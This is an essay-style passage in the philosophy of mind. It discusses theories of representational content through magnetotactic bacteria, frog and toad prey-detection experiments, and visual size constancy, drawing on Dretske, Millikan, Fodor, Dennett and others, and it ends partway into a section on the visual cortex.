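The state in this example is the direction a simplified northern bacterium faces. Its content could be that the local field points this way, that geomagnetic north lies this way, or that oxygen-poor water lies this way. The table shows whether each is true in five situations.

| Situation | The field points this way | Geomagnetic north lies this way | Oxygen-poor water lies this way |
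|---|---|---|---|
| At home, undisturbed | True | True | True |
| At home, with a bar magnet reversing the field | True | False | False |
| In the Southern Hemisphere | True | True | False |
| In the Southern Hemisphere, with a bar magnet reversing the field | True | False | True |
| At home, after a pulse has reversed the cell's own magnet | False | False | False |

Whether the bacterium makes a mistake beside the bar magnet depends on what its state is about. If the state is about the local field, it is accurate, and the bacterium dies because of its surroundings. Only damage to the cell would make the state inaccurate. If the state is about oxygen-poor water, the bar magnet and the change of hemisphere each produce an error on their own, but together their effects cancel and the bacterium reaches the right water by luck.

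This is the problem of distality, or why a state represents something further out in the world and not the signal that reaches the creature. The bacterium complicates the problem because oxygen-poor water does not turn the magnet, whereas a leopard does cause the light that reaches the monkey. The water is therefore not a distal cause of the bacterium's state. It lies in the direction of the field's pull because the field slopes down and the pond takes up oxygen from the air above. This makes it part of the field's environmental significance, which is what the responses should track according to Dennett's formula.

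In normal conditions all three candidates are true together, so we can't choose between them by saying that content depends on what happens in those conditions, even if this excludes bar magnets and sea voyages. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same objection about dogs. Even in good light and at a sensible distance, both a dog and its retinal projection lead to the internal state.

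The bacterium's need for oxygen-poor water also does not show that it represents such water. Dretske points out that people need vitamin C but can get enough by recognising oranges and lemons, without representing anything as containing vitamin C. Similarly, a bacterium could meet its need by representing the local magnetic field.

### More routes, and then learning

Dretske's solution was to ask what else such a creature would need for its state to be definitely about the distal condition. The following version of his argument uses an imaginary descendant of the bacterium.

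Suppose the creature has a state R that makes it swim straight ahead, and at first only the magnet can turn R on. In that case, R naturally means that the local field points ahead, and anyone who prefers this proximal reading can always adopt it.

Suppose the creature also has a second route to R, a sensor for sulphide, which is common in oxygen-poor mud, and that in its home waters each route switches R on only when oxygen-poor water lies ahead. R no longer naturally means that the field points ahead, since sulphide alone might have switched it on, and it doesn't naturally mean that there is sulphide ahead either. It does naturally mean that there is oxygen-poor water ahead, but this doesn't settle the question in favour of the distal reading, because R also naturally means that *either* the field points ahead *or* there is sulphide. This disjunction is still true when someone holds a bar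 magnet over the creature or releases sulphide into clean water, so on this reading the creature still makes no mistakes.

Finally, if the creature can learn by association, and darkness regularly accompanies the other two cues, darkness will come to switch R on as well. Later the creature may acquire another cue, or the magnet may lose its effect. The disjunction that R naturally means therefore keeps changing, and no list of cues is right for the creature's whole life, but R's correlation with oxygen-poor water stays constant. So if R has had a single indicator function throughout, it must be to indicate oxygen-poor water, and R is false when a misleading cue switches it on.

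An opponent could still offer a proximal description that never changes, such as "one of the cues that now switch R on is present". But that description would be true of R whatever the creature learned, even nonsense, so it can't help explain why the creature picks up some cues and drops others. R's connection with oxygen-poor water can help explain this.

Jerry Fodor's objection is more serious. As Dennett reports it, Dretske needs a sharp line between a learning period, in which the state acquires its meaning, and a later period, in which the meaning is fixed and the state can be false. Fodor asks whether anything marks the end of learning. Suppose the creature spends some time in a laboratory dish where the dark side is rich in oxygen, and darkness switches R on there. If the creature is still learning, R may be coming to mean "oxygen-poor water or the dark side of the dish", but if it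 has finished, R is false. Any point chosen as the end of learning seems arbitrary.

The objection succeeds if R means whatever it happened to accompany during training. It is weaker if something guides the learning. Suppose the creature keeps a cue only if following it leads to oxygen-poor water. R then has the same job from the first trial to the last, so a wrong turn during training is already an error, and nothing needs to mark the end of training. This improves the account but changes what gives R its content. The result that determines which cues survive now fixes R's meaning, and the variety of cues is only evidence that such a result is guiding the learning.

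Weigel and Pfeiffer describe earlier experiments in which sediment samples containing bacteria were kept in a reversed magnetic field. Within weeks, the predominant swimming direction relative to the field had also reversed, so that it again led cells to oxygen-poor water. It isn't known whether selection favours a minority that already swims the other way or whether individual cells switch. If it is selection, it does for the population roughly what learning does for Dretske's creature, although each cell still has only one magnet.

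Fodor also complained that Dretske's account gives no definite content to states that a creature hasn't learned. Dretske accepted this, and told Dennett in a letter that he did not think there could be innate concepts or beliefs. If monkeys were born with their fear of leopards, that fear would then involve no belief about leopards, which is a serious drawback for a theory of animal minds. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, also argues that learning and a natural meaning that stays constant over time do not guarantee that misrepresentation is possible.

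### Bennett's thermostat

Bennett arrived at a similar demand for variety by asking when one may explain behaviour by beliefs and goals. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, he points out that a single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does to keep a room at about 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Its switch closes when the switch's temperature falls to 66 degrees and opens when it rises to 70. Bennett argues that in such a case the mechanical explanation should prevail, and that it is false to explain the behaviour by saying that the thermostat "wants" the room warmer and "thinks" that closing its switch will bring this about.

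Bennett's general requirement, the "unity condition", is that an explanation by beliefs and goals is legitimate only if it unites a class of cases that no single mechanism covers. A chameleon that flicks out its tongue at a fly seems to want the fly. If we discovered that one simple link between the fly's position and the tongue's movement explained all such behavior, we would be inclined to say, "Oh, so that's all it was!" Bennett takes this reaction as evidence for his condition, which he treats as a matter of degree. The simplified bacterium fails it as badly as the thermostat does.

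Christopher Peacocke objected that, on Bennett's view, a creature with only one way of catching flies couldn't be catching them intentionally. Bennett replied that one kind of movement is enough if many different sensory clues can trigger it. The clues must have nothing in common except that each is evidence of food. If they also shared a smell that the animal could detect, the smell would be the better explanation of the movement. Like Dretske, Bennett looks for variety in the sensory inputs. When that variety is missing, Dretske thinks the proximal reading can't be ruled out, whereas Bennett thinks there are no beliefs to interpret.

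Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, doubts that variety can do this. Bennett sees a concept that unifies many inputs, but someone else can regard that concept as shorthand for "a mere disjunction of tropisms" (fixed, automatic responses). The defender of the proximal reading made the same argument about the magnet and the sulphide. Bennett's best answer also resembles Dretske's. Talk of food is more than shorthand for known responses if it lets us predict new ones, and we can trust those predictions if evolution or learning has given the animal a tendency to acquire suitable responses. Dennett agrees, and says he can't see how this answer differs from his own view.

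### What the consumer needs

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan allows the distal reading even for a creature with one magnet and no capacity to learn. In *Biosemantics* (1989), she sets aside how the magnet comes to point in a direction and looks at the consumer, the part of the system that uses an internal state to guide what happens next. In the bacterium, this is whatever propels the cell. Swimming brings the cell to safety only if the magnet points towards oxygen-poor water, whether or not that direction is north or along the earth's field. On her account, the content is the condition the consumer needs to do its job, so the right-hand column of the table is correct.

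The same answer applies to a bacterium in the Southern Hemisphere that a bar magnet happens to send downwards, and whose state is therefore true by luck. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, treat such cases as an advantage of Millikan's theory, since a theory of content should explain accidental correctness as well as error. Papineau treats vervet alarm calls in a similar way. The bacterium's state is also very unlike a human belief, because it combines a description with an instruction. DeLancey's lecture notes, *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"*, connect the magnetosome with Millikan's later idea of representations that describe the world and direct action at once.

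Dretske worried that readings of this kind would credit a state with more of a function than the facts require. Dennett thinks that too much caution makes us miss what a mechanism is for. He cites Valentino Braitenberg's speculation about why so many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve circuits that are sensitive to patterns with left-right symmetry. In nature, almost the only things that look symmetrical in this way are other animals facing the viewer, so the circuit is useful because it signals, roughly, that someone is looking at you, whether a predator, a rival or a mate. A cautious description would mention only symmetry about a vertical axis on the retina, which leaves out why the circuit is useful. Dennett doesn't think there is a principled way to make the content more exact than the circuit's uses make it.

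This imprecision is a problem for Millikan too. Martínez (2010) argues in *A Naturalistic Account of Content and an Application to Modal Epistemology* that theories starting from the properties a creature can detect yield implausibly proximal contents, while theories starting from the properties useful to the creature yield implausibly rich ones. On the second kind of theory, an animal looking for a partner would represent a fertile mate that will not die before reproducing. The bacterium's propulsion likewise needs water that is free of poisons as well as low in oxygen, so Millikan has to explain why the state doesn't represent oxygen-poor, poison-free water.

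Millikan's defender can reply that poisons were about as likely above as below, so low oxygen, rather than the absence of poison, explains why swimming down helped the bacterium's ancestors more than swimming up. The reply is convincing for the simplified bacterium, but it depends on knowing which benefit caused selection to favour the behaviour. Biologists don't know what that benefit is for the south-seekers of Salt Pond, so on Millikan's theory they don't yet know the content either.

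### Does a function make a state true or false?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept much of this biology but deny that it gives the bacterium's state any content. As Mann and Pain present the objection, teleosemantics begins with covariation, such as the magnet's tendency to point towards oxygen-poor water, and adds the function of covarying. The result is a state that is supposed to covary with something and sometimes fails to. Hutto and Myin call this tracking. They don't think tracking presents the world as being a certain way, as a belief does when it is true or false. In their view, content depends on social practices, so the states of bacteria have none.

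Mann and Pain concede that the objection may succeed against Dretske, who builds content from correlation and function. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, had already argued that Dretske's attempt to combine the two fails to produce representation. But Mann and Pain hold that Millikan's theory is built differently. The rings in a tree trunk correlate with the tree's age, but trees don't produce them for anyone to use. Honeybees that dance and the bees that watch them have evolved together, and the watchers' response determines which location a given dance is supposed to correspond to. This correspondence is a rule that comes from the joint design of the signal and the response, rather than a correlation with a function added, and a dance breaks the rule and is false if the food isn't there.

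This reply fits the bacterium less well than the bee. Nothing in the cell seems to receive a signal from the magnet, which turns the whole body. Weigel and Pfeiffer's tentative model of how such cells swim includes no part that senses the field. One can still call the flagella a consumer of the cell's direction, but the analogy with a sender and a receiver is weak. Some critics take cases like this to show that, under teleosemantics, too many things count as representations.

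Other critics grant that the bee's dance can fail but deny that this kind of failure is falsehood. Mann and Pain complain that these critics rarely say what is missing, though John Haugeland comes closer than most. He imagines a bird species that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous ones are yellow. The birds also avoid butterflies with a certain pattern of red and green stripes, though these are generally harmless. Haugeland argues that we can't say the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, since every normal member of the species avoids both. On biological grounds, we can call one bird defective but not the whole species. Mann and Pain answer that the further commitment to objective truth that Haugeland requires might rest on functions too, including those acquired through learning or culture. Millikan's account also suggests a more direct answer. The birds'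 avoidance is useful when a butterfly is poisonous, so their state is about poison, not yellow. A bird that avoids a harmless striped butterfly is therefore mistaken, even if every other bird does the same.

Hutto and Myin allow that a tracking state can be directed at something in the world and can fail by the standard of its function. Mann and Pain therefore suspect that the two sides would disagree only about the word "content" if Hutto and Myin didn't also require a state with content to present its object in one way rather than another. The woman's hope about Jones, for instance, was not a hope about the Mad Strangler. Hutto and Myin argue that natural selection can't account for such differences, because creatures that benefited from reaching a thing did so however it was described.

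Mann and Pain reply that content doesn't require different ways of presenting the same thing, and that Millikan can solve the puzzles about people like this woman without them. The defence of simple content then depends on a disputed theory of human thought. A less ambitious reply is that a bee's dance can be true or false even if bees have only one way of representing a patch of flowers. The woman has at least two ways of thinking of Jones, which a theory of human thought also has to explain.

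## The frog and the fly

A frog gives a theory of content more detail to draw on than a bacterium does, because one part of its nervous system picks out prey, another moves its tongue, and physiologists have recorded from the cells that connect them. Philosophers most often cite the experiment by Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) in *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. The researchers chose the frog partly for its limitations. It doesn't move its eyes to follow prey, and it will starve surrounded by food that doesn't move, but it leaps at anything that is about the size of an insect or worm and moves like one.

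Lettvin and colleagues opened a small flap of bone behind the frog's eye or over its brain and laid the animal on a cork platform under a moist cloth. They recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve or from the optic tectum, where those fibres end. The eye faced the inside of a grey aluminium hemisphere 14 inches across. Magnets held small objects to the inner surface, and the experimenters moved these objects with a larger magnet on the outside. Earlier researchers had mostly used spots of light. Lettvin and colleagues compare this to trying to learn a cloud observer's vocabulary by flashing lights at him.

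They found four main kinds of fibre, each of which monitors a patch of the visual field. (One degree is about the width of a little finger at arm's length.)

| Fibres | Width of the patch | What makes them fire |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast detectors | about 2° | A sharp edge, lighter or darker than the background, that moves in and may then stop |
| Convexity detectors | about 7° | A small dark object with a curved or pointed outline |
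| Moving-edge detectors | about 12° | Any visible edge, but only while it moves |
| Dimming detectors | about 15° | A fall in the light, especially near the centre of the patch |

The convexity detectors made the paper famous. Such a fibre fired when an object 3° wide or less entered its patch, and it kept firing if the object stopped there. It did not respond to a dark square 8° wide that came in edge first, but it did when a corner led. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre did not respond. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Dimming the light about 300-fold made little difference. The fibre therefore does some of what Dennett's second clause requires, since it does not respond to changes in lighting and background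 that have no bearing on whether there is an insect to catch.

Lettvin and colleagues were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers", although the objects in the recordings they print were black disks and strips. Elsewhere they name each fibre after the quality that excites it most, which is a sensible way to label fibres but a poor way to assign content. Martínez points out that some birds will sit on a very large artificial egg rather than a smaller real one. It is hard to believe that the brain state that makes them sit represents large artificial eggs.

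### Worms and antiworms

A bug perceiver ought to sort objects as the animal does. Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, looked for cells that meet this standard in the common toad. The behavioural tests began with a black square, 2.5 mm on each side, that circled a toad at a distance of 70 mm, where it covered 2° of the visual field. The experimenters then stretched the square to 2, 4, 8 or 10 times its original length. A stripe moving lengthwise resembled a worm, while one moving at right angles to its length was an "antiworm". The longest worm and antiworm both measured 25 mm by 2.5 mm and moved at the same speed, so they differed only in their orientation relative to their motion.

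The experimenters counted how often each of 20 toads turned towards the object. Toads preferred worms to antiworms, and the longer an antiworm was, the less often they turned to it. If R_W and R_A are the average responses to a worm and an antiworm of the same size, the preference is

D = (R_W − R_A) / (R_W + R_A).

D is 0 if the toads respond equally to both and 1 if they respond only to the worm.

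Ewert and colleagues then recorded from six classes of cell while similar stripes crossed the visual field. For each class, they calculated the correlation between the effect of a stripe's length on the cells' firing and its effect on the toads' turning, with 1 being a perfect match.

| Class of cell | Location | Match for worms | Match for antiworms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.8 |
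| R3 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| R4 | Retina | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| TH3 | Thalamus and pretectum | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| T5(1) | Optic tectum | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| T5(2) | Optic tectum | 0.9 | 0.9 |

All six classes match the behaviour well for worms, but only the T5(2) cells match it equally well for antiworms. Ewert and colleagues found no cell that responded only to a single shape.

Later experiments linked the T5(2) cells to toads' behavior. Ewert reports in *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* that, in freely moving toads, a T5(2) cell's firing rose steeply just before the toad turned towards a worm. An antiworm produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. Weak electric current in the layer of the tectum that contains these cells made toads try to catch prey that wasn't there. After Ewert's group destroyed the pretectal thalamus,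 a region that inhibits the T5(2) cells, the cells no longer distinguished worms from antiworms, and the toads treated every moving object as prey. When the group varied the size and distance of a square, cells in the tectum responded to its actual size, unlike cells in the retina, which responded to its apparent size.

Ewert prefers to call the T5(2) cells prey detectors, because toads also eat beetles, woodlice and millipedes, which all move lengthwise. The name raises the philosophical question again, because the cells also respond to a cardboard stripe, which isn't prey.

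### One mechanism under several descriptions

Suppose the distality problem is solved, and the state that makes a frog snap is about something out in the world. The frog snaps at a lead pellet. If the state means that a fly is there, the frog has made a mistake. If it means that a small dark thing is moving there, or that a fly or pellet is there, the frog is right. The disjunction problem is to explain why some of a state's many causes belong to its content while others only produce errors. Dennett notes that someone determined to deny the frog's mistake can keep adding alternatives to the content until the state means no more than whatever set it off. According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, this kind of indeterminacy has done more than almost anything else to persuade philosophers that a naturalistic theory of content is doomed.

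Flies fed the frog's ancestors and pellets did not, so selected function seems to explain why the frog's internal state is about flies rather than pellets. But Jerry Fodor objects that selection can't distinguish between descriptions that always applied to the same things. He says evolution is sensitive to how many flies a frog eats, but "not what description you eat them under". If the small dark things that flew past ancestral frogs were flies, a mechanism for catching flies and one for catching small dark things would have caught the same food.

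The objection holds even when the match between flies and specks is imperfect. Martínez shows this by calculating what a detector contributes to fitness under each description of its job. In a simple case of his argument, a frog snaps at 20 specks, of which 15 are flies and 5 are dirt, and 12 of the flies are nourishing. A nourishing fly adds 6 units of fitness, and any other snap subtracts 1.

| The job as described | Correct snaps | Average value | Mistaken snaps | Average value | Total |
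|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch nourishing flies | 12 | 6 | 8 | −1 | 64 |
| Catch flies | 15 | 4.6 | 5 | −1 | 64 |
| Catch small dark moving things | 20 | 3.2 | 0 | none | 64 |

Each row has the same total because the frog makes the same 20 snaps. Under a broader description, more snaps count as correct, but the average value of a correct snap falls by just enough to keep the total the same. If p is the proportion of specks that are flies, v the average value of catching a fly and c the value of catching dirt, then a correctly detected speck is worth pv + (1 − p)c on average, which here is 0.75 × 4.6 − 0.25 × 1 = 3.2. The total alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

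Biologists look at more than how many flies a frog eats, though. Dennett relies on the philosopher Elliott Sober's distinction between selection *of* a feature, which may merely have come along with something useful, and selection *for* the feature that made the difference. If the specks had all been dirt, catching them would have done the frogs no good, so the selection was for catching food rather than for catching dark things. I don't think Fodor's slogan answers this argument.

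The distinction still doesn't settle the frog's case, because a similar argument supports the view that the frog's state is about something dark. A convexity detector hardly responds to objects lighter than the background, so a frog whose flies had all been pale would have gone hungry. Darkness therefore also made a difference, at an earlier stage, by triggering the snapping that brought in food. The main rival theories start either from what triggered the snapping or from what made it useful.

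### Starting from the tongue

Ruth Millikan and David Papineau start from what the consumer of the state needs. Snapping helps a frog only if it catches food, so the state is false when a pellet triggers it. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau recognizes that the same reasoning could also support the claim that the state represents stomach filler, or even something that promotes reproduction. Catching an insect is useful only if the frog swallows it, swallowing is useful only if nutrients reach the blood, and nutrients are useful only if the frog survives to breed.

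Papineau uses the idea of a specific function to keep a state's content from extending to more remote effects. The heart helps to circulate oxygen, but so do the lungs, and if the lungs fail, the heart may still be doing its own job, which is to pump blood. Likewise, the job of the frog's prey-catching system is to catch insects. If the frog catches one and can't swallow it, the fault lies elsewhere. Papineau concludes that the state represents a flying insect in a certain direction. He doesn't appeal to what the frog wants, because frogs seem to have no central system that uses beliefs to satisfy desires. Separate visual channels guide the frog in catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from looming threats, and surgical damage can disable one without disabling the others.

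One might object that the signal also belongs to a larger system for getting food into the stomach, and so represents stomach filler. In 2003 Papineau accepted this objection and thought the content was indeterminate. He now answers that the signal enters the explanation only when we break the prey-catching system into its parts. To explain how food gets into the stomach, we need only say that one part catches prey and another swallows it, without describing how either part works.

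This is a good reason to stop at the catch, but it doesn't tell us how to describe what the frog catches. The same catch is both an insect and an item of frog food. "Flying insect" is too narrow for an animal that also leaps at worms, and much too narrow for the toad. Papineau's method supports "prey" at least as well as "flying insect", and it gives no obvious reason to prefer "prey" to "nourishing prey".

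Paul Pietroski challenges theories that start from the consumer in a different way. He imagines simple creatures called kimu, whose only enemies, the snorf, hunt at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu approach anything red. They climb hills to be nearer the sunrise, the snorf can't follow them, and the trait spreads. On a consumer-based theory, the kimu's state represents freedom from snorf, although it responds only to redness and the kimu may never have detected a snorf. Papineau replies that we find this absurd because we picture the kimu with general-purpose vision like ours. If the state informed many activities, such as finding apples and avoiding blood, the condition they all needed would be that something is red. If the state serves only to get the kimu away from snorf, he sees nothing wrong with saying that it represents freedom from snorf. The reply is consistent, but it implies that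 what a creature sees depends on how many uses it has for what it sees.

### Starting from the eye

Karen Neander uses the same notion of a specific function to reach the opposite conclusion. As Martínez reports her 1995 argument, we should divide the frog into parts until the detector is a single undivided part, and then ask what that part is supposed to detect. The detector's own contribution is to respond to small dark moving things, and by doing so it helps the whole frog catch food. Neander later defended this approach in *A Mark of the Mental*, which covers the toad's vision among many other topics. In a review, Martínez calls the book the first book-length defence of a theory that begins with the producer of a state, not its consumer.

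Neander's account stays close to the physiology. Ewert explained how toads distinguish objects in terms of a stripe's length and direction of movement, and his explanation does not depend on whether the stripe is nourishing. The account also allows for some misrepresentation. A toad with a damaged pretectum has cells that fire at antiworms, so on this account it misrepresents an antiworm as having a worm's configuration. A healthy toad that snaps at a cardboard worm does not misrepresent anything, because the stripe has the configuration that its cells are supposed to detect.

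Critics find this last result hard to accept. Martínez thinks a theory should allow an animal to be wrong just because its surroundings are unfavorable, and Papineau traces Neander's result to the assumption that a trait in a healthy animal can't fail because of its surroundings. A white hare on bare ground is an ordinary counterexample, since its coat doesn't hide it even though nothing is wrong with the hare. Buckner, in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, sees a general conflict for theories that ground content in an animal's evolutionary or learning history, because the more definite they make the content, the harder it is for them to allow for misrepresentation.

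Toads lose interest in a dummy that they see repeatedly, which might help to decide between the theories. Wang and Ewert, in *Configurational pattern discrimination in toads*, suggest that this habit may save toads from chasing leaves in the wind. A toad that loses interest in a leaf could be correcting a mistake, but it could equally well have represented the leaf accurately all along, as a small moving thing that did it no good.

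Evidence about learning gives more support to the consumer-based view, on which the toad's internal state means "food". Toads that learn to take food from a human hand lose their selectivity for worm-like shapes, and according to Ewert it returns if an experimenter inactivates the brain region involved in the learning. A defender of "food" can say that these toads have learned a new sign of the same thing. If the content is instead "worm-like shape", then either it has changed or the toad is mistaken every time it takes food from the hand.

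Martínez argues that each starting point leads to implausible contents when taken alone, and his diagnosis fits this dispute well. He proposes asking why the properties an animal can detect keep occurring together with the ones it can use. Flies are small, dark, mobile and nourishing, and they remain so across generations because flies produce more flies. If nothing held these properties together, a detector of dark specks would soon have stopped being useful to the frog. Martínez therefore takes the content to be the whole cluster of properties together with whatever maintains it, which in this case is the fly. A pellet has only part of the cluster, so it produces an error, and there is no need to choose between darkness and nourishment as the content.

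This answer seems to me the most promising for an animal that eats one kind of thing. It is less clear how it applies to the toad, which eats several. Worms, beetles and woodlice each form a cluster, but different processes maintain the clusters, and the only cluster that covers all three may be as loose as "small invertebrate".

### Fodor's alternative

Fodor wanted to do without selection altogether. His own theory, asymmetric dependence, which Papineau describes as perhaps the best-known causal theory of content, asks which of a state's causal connections depend on which others. In simplified form, a state S means X if:

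1. It is a law that Xs cause S.
2. If anything other than an X causes S, it does so only because Xs cause S.
3. Xs would still cause S even if the other things did not.

The definition works well for someone who sees a cow on a dark night and thinks "horse". The cow produces the thought only because horses do. If horses didn't tend to make this person think "horse", a badly lit cow wouldn't either, but horses would still produce the thought if better night vision stopped cows from doing so. The thought is therefore about horses, and the person has mistaken the cow for one. Only the current dependence between these connections matters, not their history.

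For the lead pellet to cause a mistake in the same way, its ability to trigger the frog's state would have to depend on the fly's, and not the other way round. But flies and pellets both trigger the state by being small, dark and mobile. If we rewired the frog to ignore such things, neither would trigger it, whereas if all flies or all pellets were pale, the other kind still would. The dependence between them is therefore symmetrical. Both depend on the connection between the state and small dark moving things, so on Fodor's theory, as on Neander's, responding to a pellet is not a mistake.

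The retina causes more trouble, because a small dark moving thing affects the frog only by producing a pattern of light in its eye. If the pattern stopped triggering the frog's internal state, the object would stop triggering it too. But if there were no such objects, a projector could still produce the pattern. By the same reasoning as before, the state is about the pattern on the retina, which is the distality problem again. Fodor replied that one kind of object can affect us through indefinitely many patterns, so no particular pattern is essential, and an open-ended list of patterns is not the sort of thing that features in a law. This resembles Dretske's appeal to multiple routes, and it is more convincing for a person who recognises horses than for a frog with convexity detectors.

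Ewert's electrode is an even harder case. Current in the tectum makes a toad snap, and it would presumably do so even if the toad were blind. If so, the current's effect doesn't depend on the effect of worms, specks or anything else the toad can see, and no content outside the toad's head satisfies the second condition.

### Whether there is always an answer

Dennett thinks the search for the exact content assumes a fact that may not exist. He holds, about functions as about Tom's beliefs, that nothing further decides between two equally good interpretations. Natural selection never represents its reasons, so when we try to read them, "there is no text to be interpreted". Dennett applies this to artefacts and animals, and also to human thoughts, since evolution designed us too.

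Dennett's example is Braitenberg's symmetry detector, a circuit that signals, roughly, that another animal is facing you. When it switches on, an animal normally turns towards whatever set it off, and a fish also prepares to flee. Church façades set it off too. To decide whether it is still a predator detector, Dennett asks what an engineer would install in a fish. A more reliable device might be slow and bulky, whereas this one is fast and can pick out a well-hidden predator, though it gives some false alarms. That is a reason to call it a very good predator detector and to count the façade as a false alarm, but it doesn't settle whether the circuit's content is "predator" or "predator, rival or mate".

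In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, Millikan replies that Dennett risks confusing what happened with what we can find out about it. She writes, "Indeterminate evidence for history is not indeterminate history". Two accounts of why a circuit spread may fit everything biologists know, even though only one is true.

She also rejects the comparison with human language that partly motivates Dennett's pessimism. W. V. Quine argued that a translator could assign different meanings to some of a foreigner's words and still fit everything the foreigner says by adjusting the meanings of other words. That argument assumes that each meaning depends on many others. Evolution doesn't work by inference from one belief to another, so uncertainty about what it selected the frog's eye for can't spread in this way to every other organ.

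Millikan accepts that selection sometimes leaves content unsettled. The peacock's tail is a compromise between attracting mates and being able to fly, and a nerve signal could be a compromise between two kinds of information that the animal needs for different purposes. Content can also be vague. She allows that there may be no principled way to decide whether the frog's state represents a fly, nutrition for a frog, or certain protein molecules. But she rules out "black speck" and "shadow on the retina", because neither darkness nor the shadow plays a direct causal part in how flicking the tongue helps frogs reproduce.

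Neander's supporters needn't accept Millikan's restriction to what happens after the flick. The frog would never have flicked its tongue without the dark speck, and selection acted on the whole process, from the light entering the eye to the frog's offspring. Millikan adopts the restriction because she begins with the consumer, so her argument against the speck is only as strong as the case for beginning there.

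Millikan and Dennett disagree less about the frog than their general statements suggest. Neither insists on choosing between fly and food, and both would allow that the frog can be wrong about the pellet. They differ over the symmetry detector. Dennett would say that if two accounts of its function were equally good, there would be no further fact about which was right. Millikan would look at what the circuit did for the ancestors of today's fish. If it spread only because it helped them escape predators, then on her view it is a predator detector, even if we can never establish this. If it also helped them find mates and face rivals, its content may be no more specific than that another animal is looking at the fish, since that is what those encounters had in common.

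## Seeing constant size through changing images

The prey-detecting cells in a toad's tectum respond to the actual size of a square, whatever its distance. Human vision does the same over a much greater range. A woman who walks away down a street doesn't seem to shrink, although her image on the viewer's retina gets smaller. Psychologists call this size constancy. Vision also has constancies for lightness and shape, so a grey cup looks evenly grey when half of it is in shadow, and a door looks rectangular even from the side. Each depends on a constancy mechanism, which keeps an internal state the same for a given distal feature while the proximal signals change.

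The size of the image depends on the visual angle, the angle that an object fills at the eye. For an object of height S at distance D, centred on the line of sight, the angle is

θ = 2 arctan(S / 2D).

A person 1.8 metres tall fills about 20 degrees at 5 metres and about 10 degrees at 10 metres. The angle alone can't reveal her height, because a child 0.9 metres tall also fills about 10 degrees at 5 metres. But if the brain also has an estimate of the distance, D′, then the apparent height S′ can be

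S′ = 2D′ tan(θ/2),

which gives 1.8 metres in both of the woman's positions. The brain need not do trigonometry. The equation describes the result that any successful mechanism has to approximate, using such cues to distance as perspective, the focus of the lens and the difference between the two eyes' views.

The equation also predicts what happens when a distance cue misleads. If the woman is 10 metres away but seems to be only 5 metres away, she should look 0.9 metres tall. If she seems to be 15 metres away, she should look 2.7 metres tall. *Empiricist View*, a textbook chapter on perceived size and shape, describes a demonstration by Adelbert Ames. He used an afterimage, the patch that people go on seeing after they look at a bright light, which has a fixed size on the retina. Viewers saw the patch against a card that never moved, but Ames used other objects to make the card seem nearer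 or farther away. The patch looked smaller when the card seemed nearer and larger when it seemed farther. The viewers' eyes and brains were working normally, but the mechanism that usually gets size right had received a misleading cue.

Constancy involves more than an unchanging response, since a gauge stuck at 1.8 metres would also give one. *Perceptual constancy* says that the usual textbook definition can't be quite right by itself, and describes perception as separating the incoming energy into the distal features that contributed to it. The woman at 10 metres looks as tall as before, but farther away. The change in her image doesn't matter for judging her height, but it does matter for judging when she will arrive. So which variation is irrelevant, in Dennett's sense, depends on the question that a particular internal state helps to answer.

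### Discs in a dark corridor

Holway and Boring (1941), in *Determinants of Apparent Visual Size with Distance Variant*, measured how much size constancy depends on cues to distance. An observer sat where two long, dark corridors met. In one corridor, a projector threw a disc of light onto a screen 10 feet away. In the other, a second projector threw a disc onto a screen set at distances from 10 to 120 feet. They enlarged the second disc in proportion to its distance, so that it always filled one degree of visual angle. It was about 2 inches across at 10 feet and 25 inches at 120 feet. The observer looked back and forth while an experimenter adjusted the near disc until the two looked the same size.

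Here the image stayed the same size while the object's size changed, the reverse of the everyday case. With both eyes open, the five observers' average settings of the near disc ranged from 20.6 to 28.4 inches when they matched it to the farthest disc. If they had gone by the image, they would have set it to about 2 inches every time.

Holway and Boring then removed cues to distance. They covered one of the observer's eyes, and next placed a metal disc with a 1.8 mm hole in front of the other, which probably made the eye's focus less useful for judging distance. Average settings for the farthest disc fell to between 7.4 and 16.4 inches. Finally, they built a tunnel of black cloth, up to 100 feet long, to block faint reflections from the corridor's walls and polished floor. Two observers looked through it at a disc nearly 21 inches across from 100 feet away, and their matches averaged 6.0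 and 6.8 inches.

The table gives the rate at which the matching disc grew as the other disc moved away. A value of 1 means observers matched real size, and 0 means they matched visual angle.

| Viewing condition | Measured | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| One eye | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| One eye, small hole | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| One eye, small hole, tunnel | 0.22 | 0.08 |

The correction deals with an odd result, a value above 1, which would mean that objects look larger as they recede. Observers set the near disc too large even when both discs were 10 feet away, so Holway and Boring suspected a fault in the apparatus and adjusted all four values. They chose the adjustment partly because they thought the true value for two eyes had to be below 1. The order of the conditions is therefore more trustworthy than the corrected numbers. The sample was also small and included Holway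 and Boring themselves.

They called their conclusion "hardly more than a restatement of the obvious": if retinal size is the only evidence left, perceived size has to follow it. The result is still useful for Dennett's purposes. The observers had the same brains in the tunnel as outside it and were trying to judge the same thing, but they did worse in the tunnel because a syntactic engine can track a distal property only through signals that depend on it.

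### An illusion in the visual cortex

The brain might first register the size of the image and correct for distance later. The primary visual cortex, or V1, would be a natural place for the uncorrected version, because it is the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes and is laid out as a map of the retina. Two images of the same size should therefore activate equal areas of V1.

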